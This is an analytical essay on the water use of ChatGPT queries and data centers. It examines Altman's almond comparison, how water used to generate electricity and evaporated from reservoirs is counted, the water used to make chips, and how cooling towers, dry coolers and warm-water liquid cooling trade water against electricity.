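Altman's comparison with almonds is almost certainly his old figure in another form. Tom's Hardware quotes him as "doing this from memory, it might be wrong, but it's close". *Should you feel guilty using ChatGPT?*, from Tom's Guide, notes that 3.2 gallons (about 12 liters) is a published water footprint for one California almond. Dividing that by the old figure of 0.000085 gallons per query gives about 37,600, which rounds to Altman's 38,000. The comparison therefore provides no information about the models OpenAI introduced in the fifteen months between the two statements.

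Tom's Guide concluded instead that Altman had contradicted himself. It used a more common estimate of 1.1 gallons per almond, which spread over 38,000 queries is 0.11 milliliters each, a third of his 2025 figure. At his 2025 figure, 1.1 gallons would cover about 13,000 queries (Tom's Guide says 11,000). But Altman very likely used the estimate of 12 liters per almond, since it closely matches his 2025 figure when divided by 38,000. If so, he didn't contradict himself.

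The two almond figures differ because they count different water. Hydrologists divide a crop's footprint into green water, which is rain that the plants take up from the soil; blue water, which is drawn from rivers, lakes and aquifers; and grey water, which is the amount needed to dilute the resulting pollution to an acceptable level. The Almond Board of California (2022), an industry body, uses the same three categories in its chart of almond footprints. The 12-liter figure includes all three. The 1.1-gallon figure covers irrigation and is close to the "around a gallon" that, according to the Pacific Institute, many news stories repeated when criticizing almond growers.

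The irrigation figure is a fairer comparison with ChatGPT because, as Li and colleagues point out, AI's footprint is mostly blue water, while agriculture's is mostly green. Counting rain and hypothetical dilution water in the almond's footprint makes a query look better than it should.

The per-query figure also needs correcting if it is to include the water used to generate electricity. At 0.5 to 5.4 milliliters per query, growing one almond uses as much water as about 800 to 9,000 queries if the almond takes 1.1 gallons, or about 2,200 to 26,000 if it takes 12 liters. Media Bias Fact Check's *Does one California almond use as much water as 38,000 ChatGPT queries?* (2026) summarizes a fact check that reached a similar range, 1,000 to 10,000, and rated Altman's claim "mostly false".

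That rating is fair to the number, but Altman's broader point holds up. Even at the lowest of these ratios, growing an ounce of almonds (about 23 kernels) takes as much water as some 18,000 text queries, or 50 queries a day for almost a year. People worried about their own water use would save little by giving up short questions to a chatbot.

### What 0.95 liters per kilowatt-hour would mean

If Altman's 2025 figures of 0.34 watt-hours and 0.32 milliliters describe the same query, they imply a water intensity of about 0.95 liters per kilowatt-hour. Whether that is plausible depends on what he included, and either answer is hard to reconcile with something else he has said.

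If the figure of 0.95 liters per kilowatt-hour covers only cooling, it is ordinary, between the 0.55 that Microsoft reported for its American data centers and Google's 1.15. But using that much water on site would mean that the data centers behind ChatGPT still relied substantially on evaporative cooling in June 2025, eight months before Altman said "we don't do that". OpenAI's suppliers may have switched to other cooling methods in those months. If so, his almond comparison used an outdated figure, which also doesn't fit his remark in the same interview that a modern data center uses as much water as an office building.

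If Altman's figure covers all water use, as he said in September, the 0.95 liters per kilowatt-hour it implies must include water used by power plants, and that is remarkably low. Tom's Hardware quotes him describing the almond comparison as "total true water accounting, not just what's running in one data center". The paper by Ren's team gives an American average of 3.14 liters per kilowatt-hour for generating electricity, before any cooling. Texas had the lowest value, 1.29, of the 17 American states and foreign countries the team calculated. Altman's implied figure is also below 1.37, the lowest combined intensity in the American studies.

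A data center without evaporative cooling can still consume water through the electricity it uses. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) estimates that developing a set of language models consumed 15.9 million liters of water, all of it in generating electricity. The data center used a closed loop with no evaporative cooling, so its on-site water use for cooling was zero.

A total of 0.95 is possible with the right power supply. Wind and solar would lower the total, as would hydropower if OpenAI left out evaporation from reservoirs. Masley calculates that leaving it out reduces the estimate for a GPT-3 request in Washington State from 47.5 milliliters to about 5.5. A company can also count the renewable power it has bought under contract instead of the power its local grid delivers, and Li and colleagues note that this may lower the reported footprint. OpenAI has not said that it did any of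 this.

The simpler reading is that Altman's figure covers only cooling, which Tom's Guide also considers almost certain. If so, he was wrong in September to describe the comparison as total accounting. Adding the water used to generate the electricity, at the American average, would raise his 0.32 milliliters to about 1.4, which is still very little water.

### Why an average query is hard to define

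All of these calculations assume that queries are similar, which is reasonable for short text exchanges. But a language model needs computation for every token it produces, so longer outputs use more energy. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before it shows the user a few sentences.

An agent carries out a task in steps, such as searching the web, writing code, running it and fixing the errors, and it calls the language model again at each step. One message from the user may set off hundreds of calls but still count as one query by the usual definition. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, estimate that agents can multiply the energy of a single answer by ten, a hundred or more. Their estimate is rough because they worked from published data and made no measurements. A thousandfold increase on 0.34 watt-hours would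 bring one agent task to 340 watt-hours and, at the American average water intensity, about 1.4 liters of water.

A single video request uses a lot of energy. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that an AI-generated video takes about 100 watt-hours of electricity in total, including model training and the 24.4 watt-hours the AI chips use for one generation. At the same American average, 100 watt-hours correspond to about 0.4 liters of water. A bottle of water is therefore a roughly correct estimate for a generated video, though it is far off for an email. The water use of images is less clear. Mytton listed them among the things Altman's figure leaves open, and none of the estimates in the table covers them.

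The "average" energy use of a query can mean the median or the mean, and the two can differ widely when a few queries use hundreds of times more energy than the rest. In an invented example of 1,000 queries, 990 use 0.3 watt-hours each and 10 use 100 each. The median, or middle value, is 0.3 watt-hours, while the mean, the total divided by the number of queries, is about 1.3. The median describes a typical query, but only the mean can be multiplied by the number of queries to get the total energy used.

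Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because they found that small groups of energy-intensive queries distorted the mean, and that these outliers varied widely over time. They calculated the median in an unusual way, ranking the models behind Gemini by mean energy per query and reporting the mean for the model that handled the middle query. They did not publish the overall mean. Altman wrote "average" without saying which kind he meant.

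The typical query also changes quickly. Google reports that the energy used by its median text query fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, mostly because its models improved. Some of the drop may come from sending ordinary questions to smaller models, which lowers the median even if the hardest questions use as much energy as before. An estimate for a text query can become too high within a year, and it doesn't cover the other kinds of tasks people start to use.

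### All of ChatGPT's queries together

OpenAI confirmed in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion queries a day, more than 330 million of them from the United States, as TechRound reported. According to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, the company has not published a newer daily count.

At Altman's figure of 0.000085 gallons each, those queries use about 212,000 gallons (0.8 million liters) of water a day. Including the water used to generate their electricity, at 0.5 to 5.4 milliliters per query, they consume roughly 0.3 to 3.5 million gallons a day. EcoLogits's estimate of 6.11 milliliters for an email would bring the total to 4 million gallons. By comparison, Masley's estimate for all American data centers and their power plants in 2023 was 200 to 250 million gallons a day, and the request for the single data center that alarmed Newton County's water authority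 was for 6 million gallons a day.

These totals exclude training, which adds little per query for a heavily used model. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* cites 7,200 megawatt-hours for training GPT-4. At 0.3 watt-hours per query, ChatGPT's users would use that much energy in about ten days. Newer models may have taken far more energy to train.

The number of daily queries has probably grown well past 2.5 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* reported in mid-2026 that ChatGPT was about to reach a billion weekly users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* also found that users sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If the number of queries doubled to 5 billion, the estimated water use would double to between 0.6 million and 7 million gallons a day.

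Total water use could depend more on what people ask for than on how many queries they send. If one query in a hundred used 100 watt-hours, as generating a video does, the original 2.5 billion queries would take almost four times as much electricity. At the same water intensities, they would consume between 1.2 and 14 million gallons a day, although the median query would use the same amount as before.

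## Counting the water used to make electricity and chips

The high and low totals for ChatGPT's queries differ more than tenfold because the high one is based on 15.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour and the low one on 1.37. Both figures combine values that Masanet collected from studies of American data centers for his October 2026 review. Most of the gap comes from the water used to generate electricity. Researchers choose among published factors for that water, which differ in age and in what they include, so estimates can end up this far apart without arithmetic errors or bias.

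### A 24-fold spread for one country in one year

Masanet assessed 31 studies, nine in ten of them published since 2023. He calculated the more than twentyfold range in direct water consumption for the United States in 2030 as part of a longer example. The example applies the standard formula twice, once with the lowest national values in those studies and once with the highest. He took the electricity figures from two scenarios by EPRI, an American energy research institute.

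| Step | Low path | High path |
|---|---|---|
| Computing electricity (billion kWh) | 295 | 612 |
| WUE (liters per kWh) | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| Direct consumption (liters) | 66 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| EWIF (liters per kWh) | 1.11 | 7.6 |
| Indirect consumption (liters) | 341 billion | 8.1 trillion |
| Total (liters) | about 0.4 trillion | about 9.7 trillion |

The totals range from about 290 million to 7 billion gallons a day, a roughly 24-fold difference. By Masley's figures for national consumption, that is between 0.2 and 6 percent of the fresh water the country consumes. On both paths, power plants account for about 84 percent of the total.

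EWIF, the water used to generate a kilowatt-hour, affects the total most. Raising it to 7.6 on the low path, with everything else unchanged, increases the total almost sixfold, to 2.4 trillion liters. Switching to the high WUE instead gives 1.1 trillion, and the high electricity scenario gives 0.8 trillion. If both paths used the same EWIF, the spread would shrink from 24-fold to between fourfold and sevenfold, depending on which value they shared.

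The two totals are not a forecast range, because heavy computing need not coincide with water-intensive power plants. Masanet did take each WUE from the same source as the PUE beside it, so those pairs describe plausible data centers. More extreme totals are also possible. EPRI compared nine projections of American data centers' total electricity use in 2030 and found results from 235 billion to more than 1,000 billion kilowatt-hours.

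### How power plants use water

Steam power plants cool their steam in one of two ways. Once-through plants return nearly all the river or sea water they take, while recirculating plants take far less but evaporate much of it in towers.

Xylem's *Watering the New Economy* (2026), the report with Global Water Intelligence that Fortune cited on evaporative cooling, gives the average amount of water each kind of plant withdraws and the share it returns. Consumption is the amount withdrawn minus the amount returned.

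| Power source | Withdrawal (liters per kWh) | Share returned | Consumption (liters per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and other thermal | 69.6 | 97% | 2.1 |
| Nuclear | 52.9 | 96% | 2.1 |
| Gas | 10.2 | 91% | 0.9 |
| Renewables | 0 | n/a | 0 |

Coal plants withdraw seven times as much water as gas plants but consume only a little more than twice as much. Electricity's share of data centers' water use also depends on the measure. In Xylem's estimate for the world's data centers in 2025, power plants account for 95 percent of water withdrawals but only 54 percent of consumption.

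Withdrawals and consumption can also show different trends. Power companies have been moving from once-through to recirculating cooling because large intakes and warm discharges harm marine life. According to Xylem, this has reduced withdrawals, but total consumption has stayed level and plants have come to depend more on fresh water.

Researchers also have to decide which power plants supply a data center. Many use the average mix on the regional grid. Xylem instead credits data center companies with the renewable power they generate, buy under contract or claim through certificates, which brings renewables to 67 percent of their supply in 2025. It subtracts that power from other customers' supply, which leaves them with 29 percent renewables. Xylem argues that grid averages ignore the wind and solar farms these companies help to finance, but buying a certificate from a distant wind farm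 doesn't change how a gas plant near the data center runs. Xylem's method helps explain why it attributes only about half of data centers' water consumption to electricity, while Guidi and Dominici attribute three-quarters, although Xylem's figure covers the whole world and theirs covers only the United States.

A third option is to look at which plants increase their output when a new data center connects. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, recommend this approach for air pollution and note that in the United States the extra power often comes from fossil fuels, mainly natural gas. The same reasoning should hold for water. If gas plants meet the new demand, Xylem's averages imply about 0.9 liters of water consumed per kilowatt-hour, well below most of the national averages in use.

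### Charging a dam with its reservoir's evaporation

A hydroelectric dam loses water through evaporation from its reservoir, not through its turbines. The share of that loss attributed to electricity depends on convention, and Masanet shows how much two accounting choices can change that share.

Analysts can count gross evaporation, which is all the water that evaporates from the reservoir, or net evaporation, which subtracts what the river, soil and plants on the site would have lost without the dam. They can attribute all of it to electricity or divide it among the reservoir's uses, which often include irrigation, flood control and recreation. The American factor of 84 liters per kilowatt-hour comes from attributing all the gross evaporation to electricity. Dividing net evaporation equally among all the uses gives 4.32 liters per kilowatt-hour from the same data.

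Even a small share of hydropower can then account for most of the total. Suppose a hypothetical grid gets 5 percent of its electricity from dams and the rest from plants that consume 1.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. If hydropower is counted at 84 liters per kilowatt-hour, the grid averages 5.6 liters, and dams account for three-quarters of that. If it is counted at 4.32 liters, the average is 1.6, and dams account for about an eighth. The same choice led to the very high estimate for a GPT-3 request in Washington State.

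It also accounts for much of the 24-fold spread. Common power plants other than dams consume less than 5 liters per kilowatt-hour, so the high EWIF, 7.6, almost certainly includes a lot of water attributed to reservoirs. The low EWIF, 1.11, comes from *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) and excludes hydropower.

A widely used guide from 2020 treats all the water that passes through hydropower turbines as withdrawn, even though it remains available downstream. Its withdrawal factors can be more than 1,000 times its consumption factors for the same region.

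Gross evaporation is a real loss, and in a dry basin it may be the number that matters to a water manager. But it is hard to defend as a measure of data centers' water use, because it includes water that would have evaporated without the dam and attributes the farmers' share to electricity. Even the lower figure may overstate the effect of an additional customer, because evaporation depends mainly on the reservoir's surface and climate and would change little if a data center bought more of the dam's power.

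Researchers should state which convention they use, but few do. Of the studies that estimated indirect water, 85 percent neither mentioned hydropower's part in their factors nor explained how they counted evaporation. Masanet scored the studies from 1 to 3 on each of 14 good practices, and this practice had the lowest average, 1.2. Three studies explained how they divided evaporation among a reservoir's uses, but two of them didn't say whether they started from the gross or the net amount.

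### Power-plant data from the 1990s

Masanet traced the 7.6 figure from a 2025 forecast of American data centers' footprint to a 2016 government laboratory report, and from there to a 2003 paper on power plants' water use, which used data from 1995 to 2000. A projection for 2030 based on that figure therefore reflects the power supply of at least 30 years earlier, before wind and solar had grown and coal had declined, and probably overstates how much water electricity will need.

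Low estimates can rest on old data too. Guidi and Dominici's factors for fossil and nuclear plants may rest partly on measurements up to 43 years older than the period they studied. The largest potential gap Masanet found in any study was 56 years. The international standard for WUE, issued in 2022, also gives example factors from 2002. Researchers keep using such values largely because deriving new ones is a major project, but more than half of the studies gave no reason for the EWIF they chose.

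Studies may also reach similar totals because they copied the same number, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Of the 27 studies that estimated direct water use, ten took their cooling figures from simulations that go back to a single model, which Masanet helped develop. Another ten relied on two estimates published in 2016. Only three used recent figures that operators had reported or advertised, and four didn't disclose their source.

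Masanet assigned the scores himself, and another reader might grade some studies differently. But he published his reasons for each score, and the chain of citations behind the 7.6 doesn't depend on his grading.

### Why count indirect water, and why keep it apart

The main argument for counting indirect water is its size. On either of Masanet's paths, an estimate that covered only cooling would miss about five-sixths of the water. It would also leave out the extra water power plants can use when data centers use dry cooling. Power plants' water use can also cause shortages. According to Xylem, a lack of fresh water for cooling cut the potential growth of India's power sector by 20 percent in 2016.

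The argument for counting electricity-related water separately from cooling water begins with location. Cooling strains dry western and south-central basins, while Guidi and Dominici found that water use for electricity is concentrated in a few eastern grid regions that burn a lot of fossil fuel. Of the 24 organizations that balance supply and demand on the grids serving the data centers they studied, 3 account for 59 percent of the electricity-related water. A town in Texas gains nothing when a power plant in the East uses less water, and a combined total for cooling and electricity hides that.

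The water also differs in quality. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026), which Masanet co-wrote, notes that some data centers draw most of their cooling water from drinking-water supplies. Power plants rarely do. A gallon of treated water in a small town generally costs more to replace than a gallon from a large river. Some data centers, however, cool with recycled wastewater, as the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona has done since 1985.

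There is also a statistical reason. An operator can meter its on-site water use, but indirect use depends on a factor that varies sevenfold between published American studies. Adding the two gives a total hardly more reliable than the indirect estimate.

Indirect water is still worth counting. Researchers can publish it alongside the on-site number and let readers use the one that fits their question. A town considering a building permit needs the on-site number, while a regulator planning new power plants needs the indirect one.

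### Water for making chips

Chip factories repeatedly rinse silicon wafers with ultrapure water, which contains almost no minerals, particles or organic matter. Making one liter takes up to four liters of ordinary water. More advanced chips need more etching and cleaning steps, so Xylem expects the industry's water use per wafer layer to rise 27 percent by 2030. Factories often send the used rinse water to their cooling towers but rarely purify it for rinsing again, partly because small organic molecules build up in it.

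According to Xylem, 29 percent of these factories are in areas of extremely high water stress. During a drought in 2021, the chipmaker TSMC spent $28.6 million trucking water to its plants in Taiwan.

AI's share of this water is much harder to estimate. Only five of the 31 studies in Masanet's review quantify embodied water, and one of those counts only the water embodied in electricity for desalination. Xylem estimates that half an hour of intensive AI use, such as generating code, withdraws 616 milliliters of water. Power plants account for 458 of that and cooling for 28, which leaves about 130 for making the chips, assuming a chip lasts two and a half years. By Altman's figure, that half hour uses as much electricity as 96 ordinary queries, so the total comes to 6.4 milliliters withdrawn per query, of which 9 percent, or about 0.6 milliliters, is consumed.

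In its best-known projections, Xylem expects annual withdrawals to rise 129 percent, from 23.7 trillion liters in 2025 to more than 54 trillion in 2050. The 2025 figure is 3.7 percent of all industrial withdrawals. The percentages below are Xylem's. The volumes for chips, and for power in 2050, come from Quiroz-Gutierrez in Fortune, and the other volumes are calculated from these figures.

| Annual withdrawals (trillion liters) | 2025 | 2050 | Change |
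|---|---|---|---|
| Power for data centers and chip factories | 18.9 | 22.3 | +18% |
| Chip factories | 4.1 | 29.3 | +613% |
| Data centers, on site | about 0.75 | about 2.8 | +272% |

Chip factories account for more than four-fifths of the increase. Yet Xylem's press release, *AI’s Water Demand to Surge Nearly 130% by 2050* (2026), attributes 54 percent of it to power generation, 42 percent to chips and 4 percent to data centers. That is impossible if water for power grows by only 18 percent. The percentages are close to each sector's share of total withdrawals in 2050, but with the figures for chips and power swapped, so someone may have mislabeled them.

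The press release also attributes the whole increase to AI, but the underlying report covers every kind of data center except bitcoin mines, and every kind of chip, including those in phones and cars. Quiroz-Gutierrez repeated the attribution to AI and assigned all the water used to generate electricity to data centers, although that figure includes electricity for chip factories. He also converted 4.1 trillion liters to 1.8 trillion gallons instead of 1.08 trillion, probably because a zero was left out.

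Xylem has a commercial interest in the subject. *Watering the New Economy* recommends recycling wastewater and repairing leaks, and Xylem sells equipment for both. The report's download page also advertises Xylem's data center cooling and water recycling products beside the projections. This interest is a reason to examine the assumptions closely, but it doesn't make the numbers wrong, and some of them make the problem look smaller. For example, the report calls on-site cooling the least water-intensive part of AI's supply chain.

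Xylem's most important assumption is that the water needed per unit of power will fall 82 percent by 2050, mainly because renewables replace coal, while data centers' energy demand grows almost sevenfold. It calculates that the growth of renewables will save 103.5 trillion liters a year by then, nearly twice the total withdrawals it projects. If renewables grow much less than expected, power plants could again account for most of the increase.

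## How data centers remove heat and where the water goes

Altman's claim that data centers no longer use evaporative cooling is about the water they use on site. Nearly all of that water is lost where the cooling system releases heat into the outside air. The pipes inside the building may lose almost none, even at a site that evaporates millions of liters a day.

### From the chip to the outside air

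Masanet divides the cooling system of a typical midsize or large data center into three circuits, each of which passes heat to the next.

The innermost circuit cools the servers. Traditionally, fans blow cool air through the racks, the tall cabinets that hold them. AI chips produce too much heat in too little space for that to work well. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) puts a traditional rack at 7 to 10 kilowatts and an AI rack at 30 to more than 100. The usual solution is to pump liquid through cold plates attached to the chips. Some operators instead submerge whole servers in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. Either way, the liquid circulates without evaporating. Humidifiers use some water, and even rooms full of liquid-cooled racks may need them. Masanet considers the amount generally small, although Han and colleagues note it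 can reach millions of gallons a year at a large data center.

The heat passes into the building's own coolant circuit through a heat exchanger, where the two fluids flow close together without mixing. This circuit usually carries cold water, sometimes with antifreeze. A chiller, essentially a very large refrigerator, keeps the water cold by using an electric compressor to move its heat into the outdoor circuit. The building's circuit is also sealed, and loses water only when operators occasionally flush it.

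The outdoor circuit carries the heat, including the extra heat from the compressor, to equipment on the roof or beside the building. That equipment usually releases the heat into the air, with or without evaporating water. Some designs leave out the chiller and connect the servers' circuit directly to the outdoor one, but every design needs a final stage to move the heat out of the building.

### Cooling towers

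In an open cooling tower, warm water sprays in at the top and falls while outside air moves up through it. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat from the rest. The cooled water collects at the bottom and returns to the chiller, while warm, damp air leaves through the top.

Engineers call the mineral-laden water that operators drain from a tower blowdown, and the fresh water that replaces what drains and evaporates makeup water. If operators let the minerals reach C times their concentration in the fresh supply, the amount they drain is:

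**drained water = evaporated water ÷ (C − 1)**

A tower drains one liter for every eight it evaporates when C is 9, the value in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*. When C is 4, it drains one liter for every three it evaporates, so three-quarters of the water it takes in evaporates. Han and colleagues found about the same average share for American data centers. City homes, by comparison, consume 5 to 15 percent of the water they withdraw.

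Some operators add chemicals that let them recirculate the water for longer before draining it. They then take in less water and send less to the sewer, so a larger share of what they take in evaporates.

### Why a kilowatt-hour of heat takes about 1.5 liters

Turning liquid water into vapor takes a lot of energy, known as the latent heat of vaporization. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* uses this approximation, in kilojoules per kilogram, where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius of the air leaving the tower:

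**latent heat = 2,501 − 2.361 × T**

At 30 °C, evaporating a kilogram of water, or about a liter, absorbs about 2,430 kilojoules of heat. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules, so removing one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation alone takes 3,600 ÷ 2,430, or 1.48 liters. Temperature makes little difference, since the figure at 10 °C is 1.45 liters. Including the drained water raises the total at 30 °C to 1.67 liters if its dissolved minerals are 9 times as concentrated as in the supply water, and to almost 2 liters if they are 4 times as concentrated.

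Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data center cooled entirely by evaporation might be expected to have a WUE of around 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, though the figure varies widely with the weather. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* reports values from 0.38 to 2.63 in simulations of evaporative cooling for liquid-cooled servers, using weather data from 57 cities.

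The low values come from cold places, where outside air absorbs much of the heat by warming up. The simulated towers also stop spraying water at or below freezing. Towers in hot, dry places need more water because some of the evaporation goes into cooling the incoming air. Chillers increase water use further because the tower must also remove the heat from their compressors. All the simulated values include drained water, so they are somewhat higher than consumption in the strict sense.

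### Dry coolers, water assistance and free cooling

A dry cooler works like a car radiator. It can't cool the liquid below the temperature of the outside air, and in practice the liquid stays a few degrees warmer.

Evaporation can cool the liquid further, but not below the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that air can reach when water evaporates into it. An ordinary thermometer measures the dry-bulb temperature. The two are equal when the air is saturated with moisture, and the gap between them widens as the air gets drier. Evaporation therefore helps most in deserts, where water is often scarce.

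Water-assisted cooling, which engineers call adiabatic, combines the two approaches. A dry cooler can run without water for most of the year and spray water into the incoming air on hot days. Other data centers have no outdoor liquid circuit and blow outside air straight past the servers. Amazon says it does this about 90 percent of the time. When the outside air is above roughly 85 °F (29 °C), Amazon first draws it through a wet, spongelike material, where water evaporates into the air and cools it by five to ten degrees before it reaches the servers.

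"Free cooling" means using outside conditions to cool a data center without running a chiller. Operators can bring in cold air directly or cool the liquid with a dry cooler or cooling tower. A cooling tower still evaporates water during free cooling, but less, because the chiller's compressor is no longer adding heat.

How operators run this equipment can matter as much as which type they buy. The simulated towers had a median WUE of 1.21 when they sprayed water at outside air temperatures above 1 °C. Waiting until the air reached 20 °C cut it to 0.37, and waiting until 30 °C cut it to 0.03. Combining equipment can also save water. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a two-year trial at a U.S. government laboratory of a hybrid system that used a thermosyphon, a dry cooler in which refrigerant circulates without a pump. WUE fell from 1.27 to 0.70 without reducing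 energy efficiency.

### What "closed loop" means

A closed loop keeps circulating the same fluid. Companies that advertise one are often describing the loop that cools their servers. Even if that description is accurate, the outdoor equipment may still evaporate water.

A cooling system can evaporate water even if its outdoor loop is closed. A closed-circuit cooling tower keeps the coolant inside coils and sprays separate water over them. This keeps the coolant clean, which protects the servers, but the spray evaporates much as it would in an open tower.

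| Outdoor equipment | Does the coolant stay in a closed loop? | Does water evaporate on site? |
|---|---|---|
| Open cooling tower | No | Yes |
| Closed-circuit cooling tower | Yes | Yes, from the outside of the coils |
| Dry cooler with water assistance | Yes | Yes, when the water spray is on |
| Dry cooler | Yes | No |

The Indiana data center with the advertised closed loop has an agreement with the city that reserves 8 million gallons of water a day for the hottest weather and 4 million gallons a day of wastewater capacity. A site that only recirculated its water would need very little water or wastewater capacity.

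A closed loop needs to be filled once. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water circuit of a data center with 100 megawatts of computing equipment takes 468,000 to 1.5 million liters, about as much as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. He uses a rule of thumb of 3 to 10 gallons per ton of cooling capacity (one ton is about 3.5 kilowatts). Applying that rule to the 34,000 tons he gives for such a site produces a slightly lower range, about 390,000 to 1.3 million liters.

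If the same site removed 100 megawatts of heat by evaporation alone, it would lose about 150,000 liters of water an hour. At that rate, it would use as much water in three to ten hours as it takes to fill the circuit. None of the 31 studies Masanet reviewed counted this initial fill, but the omission barely changes their totals. For the same reason, an operator's assurance that it fills the circuit only once is of little use without information about the outdoor equipment.

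### How much electricity evaporation saves

Operators evaporate water mainly because it saves electricity. Han and colleagues cite company statements that water-cooled data centers use 25 to 35 percent less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer.

It is not clear what that range compares. One of the statements, Amazon's announcement of new data centers in Louisiana, says its approach "reduces electricity demand by 25-35%" when summer demand on the grid is highest, as quoted by the American Public Power Association. But Amazon's website says that chillers typically require 25 to 35 percent more electricity, which compares evaporation with refrigeration, not with dry coolers. That is also a smaller saving, because it means evaporation needs only 20 to 26 percent less electricity than chillers. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* gives the same 25 to 35 percent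 as the reduction in peak power for cooling alone. Cooling is only part of a data center's electricity use, so the saving for the whole site would be much smaller.

Over a full year, the saving seems to be closer to 10 percent of the site's total energy use. Google says water cooling uses about that much less energy than air cooling in many places. Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026) reports Google's estimate that the difference roughly doubles on a hot day. Han and colleagues also compare two Nevada data centers run by the same company. The one that mostly avoids evaporation has an annual PUE 6.4 to 10.2 percent higher than the one that relies on it. Google and Amazon both evaporate water and have reason to emphasize the benefits, but a gap of about 10 percent is plausible for conventional equipment.

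Han and colleagues reproduce monthly measurements from 2019 for two data centers in Phoenix, which has a hot desert climate. Such measurements are rarely public. One is a 54-megawatt site with dry coolers, and the other is a 34.5-megawatt site with cooling towers. The site with towers used less electricity for cooling and other overhead per unit of computing, but much more water. The sites may differ in other ways, so the gap may not be entirely due to the towers.

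The Arizona water figures are also surprisingly high. Han and colleagues cite monthly peaks of more than 9 liters per kilowatt-hour from the same research, about six times the water needed to remove a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation. Chillers and heavy draining would explain part of that, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it. The Phoenix measurements are good evidence that a trade-off exists, but weaker evidence of its usual size.

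Dry cooling saves water overall only if generating the extra electricity it needs uses less water than the data center saves. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) tests this for major American data center markets by comparing an evaporative system with a PUE of 1.2 to dry cooling with PUEs as high as 2.0. Total water use can still fall substantially when dry cooling raises the PUE to between 1.3 and 1.5.

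By a rough calculation using the same American average as Ren's team, 3.14 liters per kilowatt-hour generated, raising the PUE by 0.1 adds about 0.3 liters of water use at power plants for each kilowatt-hour of computing. If dry cooling saves 1.5 liters on site, the PUE would have to rise by almost 0.5 to cancel the saving. With the much higher factor of 7.6 liters, which Masanet traced to data from the 1990s, an increase of 0.2 would be enough. *Balancing Bits and Drops* also weights water by local scarcity, because a liter matters more in a dry river basin.

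Dry cooling can save water at little extra cost. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* cites a case in California where switching to it saved 12.9 million liters a month and raised total costs by 0.7 percent.

The stronger argument for evaporation is the strain that dry cooling puts on the grid on hot afternoons. Han and colleagues estimate that enough water capacity to cool 100 megawatts of computing would cost $12.5 million to $62.5 million, while generators to meet the extra peak demand from dry cooling would cost $37.2 million to $70.9 million. But their calculation doubles that extra demand, from 15 to 30 megawatts, to allow for reserve capacity. Without the doubling, the generators would cost about $19 million to $35 million, which is within the range for water, so the cheaper option would depend on the site.

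### Why warmer coolant changes the trade-off

How much extra electricity dry cooling uses depends largely on how cold the coolant has to be. Han and colleagues give example temperatures for the building's circuit of 29 °C when it serves air-cooled servers and around 40 °C when it serves liquid-cooled ones. Liquid-cooled servers can use warmer coolant because liquid takes up heat at the chip and carries it away far better than air does. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which are among the newest hardware, accept water at up to 45 °C.

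Masanet uses the rule of thumb that a dry cooler can bring liquid to within 5 °C of the outside air temperature. If the servers accept coolant at 45 °C, a dry cooler is enough in air as hot as 40 °C, with no chiller or evaporation. Most climates are cooler than that for most of the year. If the servers needed coolant at 29 °C, a chiller or evaporation would have to help whenever the outside air was above 24 °C.

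*AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* tests this idea across 19 climate zones. It finds that outdoor equipment could work without a chiller for at least 99.5 percent of the year in every zone if the coolant were at least 33 °C for evaporative systems or 49 °C for dry systems. Of the 57 cities, only Abu Dhabi required slightly warmer coolant. With coolant at 45 °C, dry coolers would be enough on 77 percent of the world's land, and at 40 °C on 71 percent.

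Dry cooling also had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature. When the coolant is much warmer than the air, a dry cooler's fans can turn slowly and use little power, while an evaporative system still runs its spray pumps. Dry cooling's advantage partly reflects an assumption that the pumps always run at full power when the tower is operating above freezing. The researchers acknowledge that switching them off when they aren't needed would save water and electricity. The difference was also small, with median PUEs of 1.075 for dry cooling and 1.083 for evaporative. With warm enough coolant, then, dry cooling no longer clearly uses more electricity than evaporative cooling.

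Ko and colleagues got a similar result when they simulated a data center in Tampa, Florida, where summers are hot and humid. With air-cooled servers, chillers and a cooling tower, the data center had a PUE of 1.43 and used 3.45 liters of water on site per kilowatt-hour of computing. With liquid-cooled servers, water at 45 °C and a dry cooler, the PUE fell to 1.25 and on-site water use fell to zero.

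Total electricity use fell by 38 percent, far more than the change in PUE suggests. Over half of the saving came from removing the fans inside the servers, which PUE counts as computing equipment. That part of the saving is due to liquid cooling at the servers, not to giving up the cooling tower. The team's third design allows a closer comparison because it also had liquid-cooled servers, but used water at 12 °C, a chiller and a tower. The warm-water design had a higher PUE than the third design for only 785 hours of the year, all in cool, dry weather with the servers at a quarter of full load.

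Warm coolant does not remove the trade-off completely, because some components in a liquid-cooled rack still give off heat into the room. Ko and colleagues assumed this was 20 percent of the heat and needed a separate chiller to remove it, since water at 45 °C is far too warm to cool a room. Han and colleagues put the share at 20 percent or more. They describe a large data center that uses dry coolers for its AI servers and evaporative assistance for its other servers.

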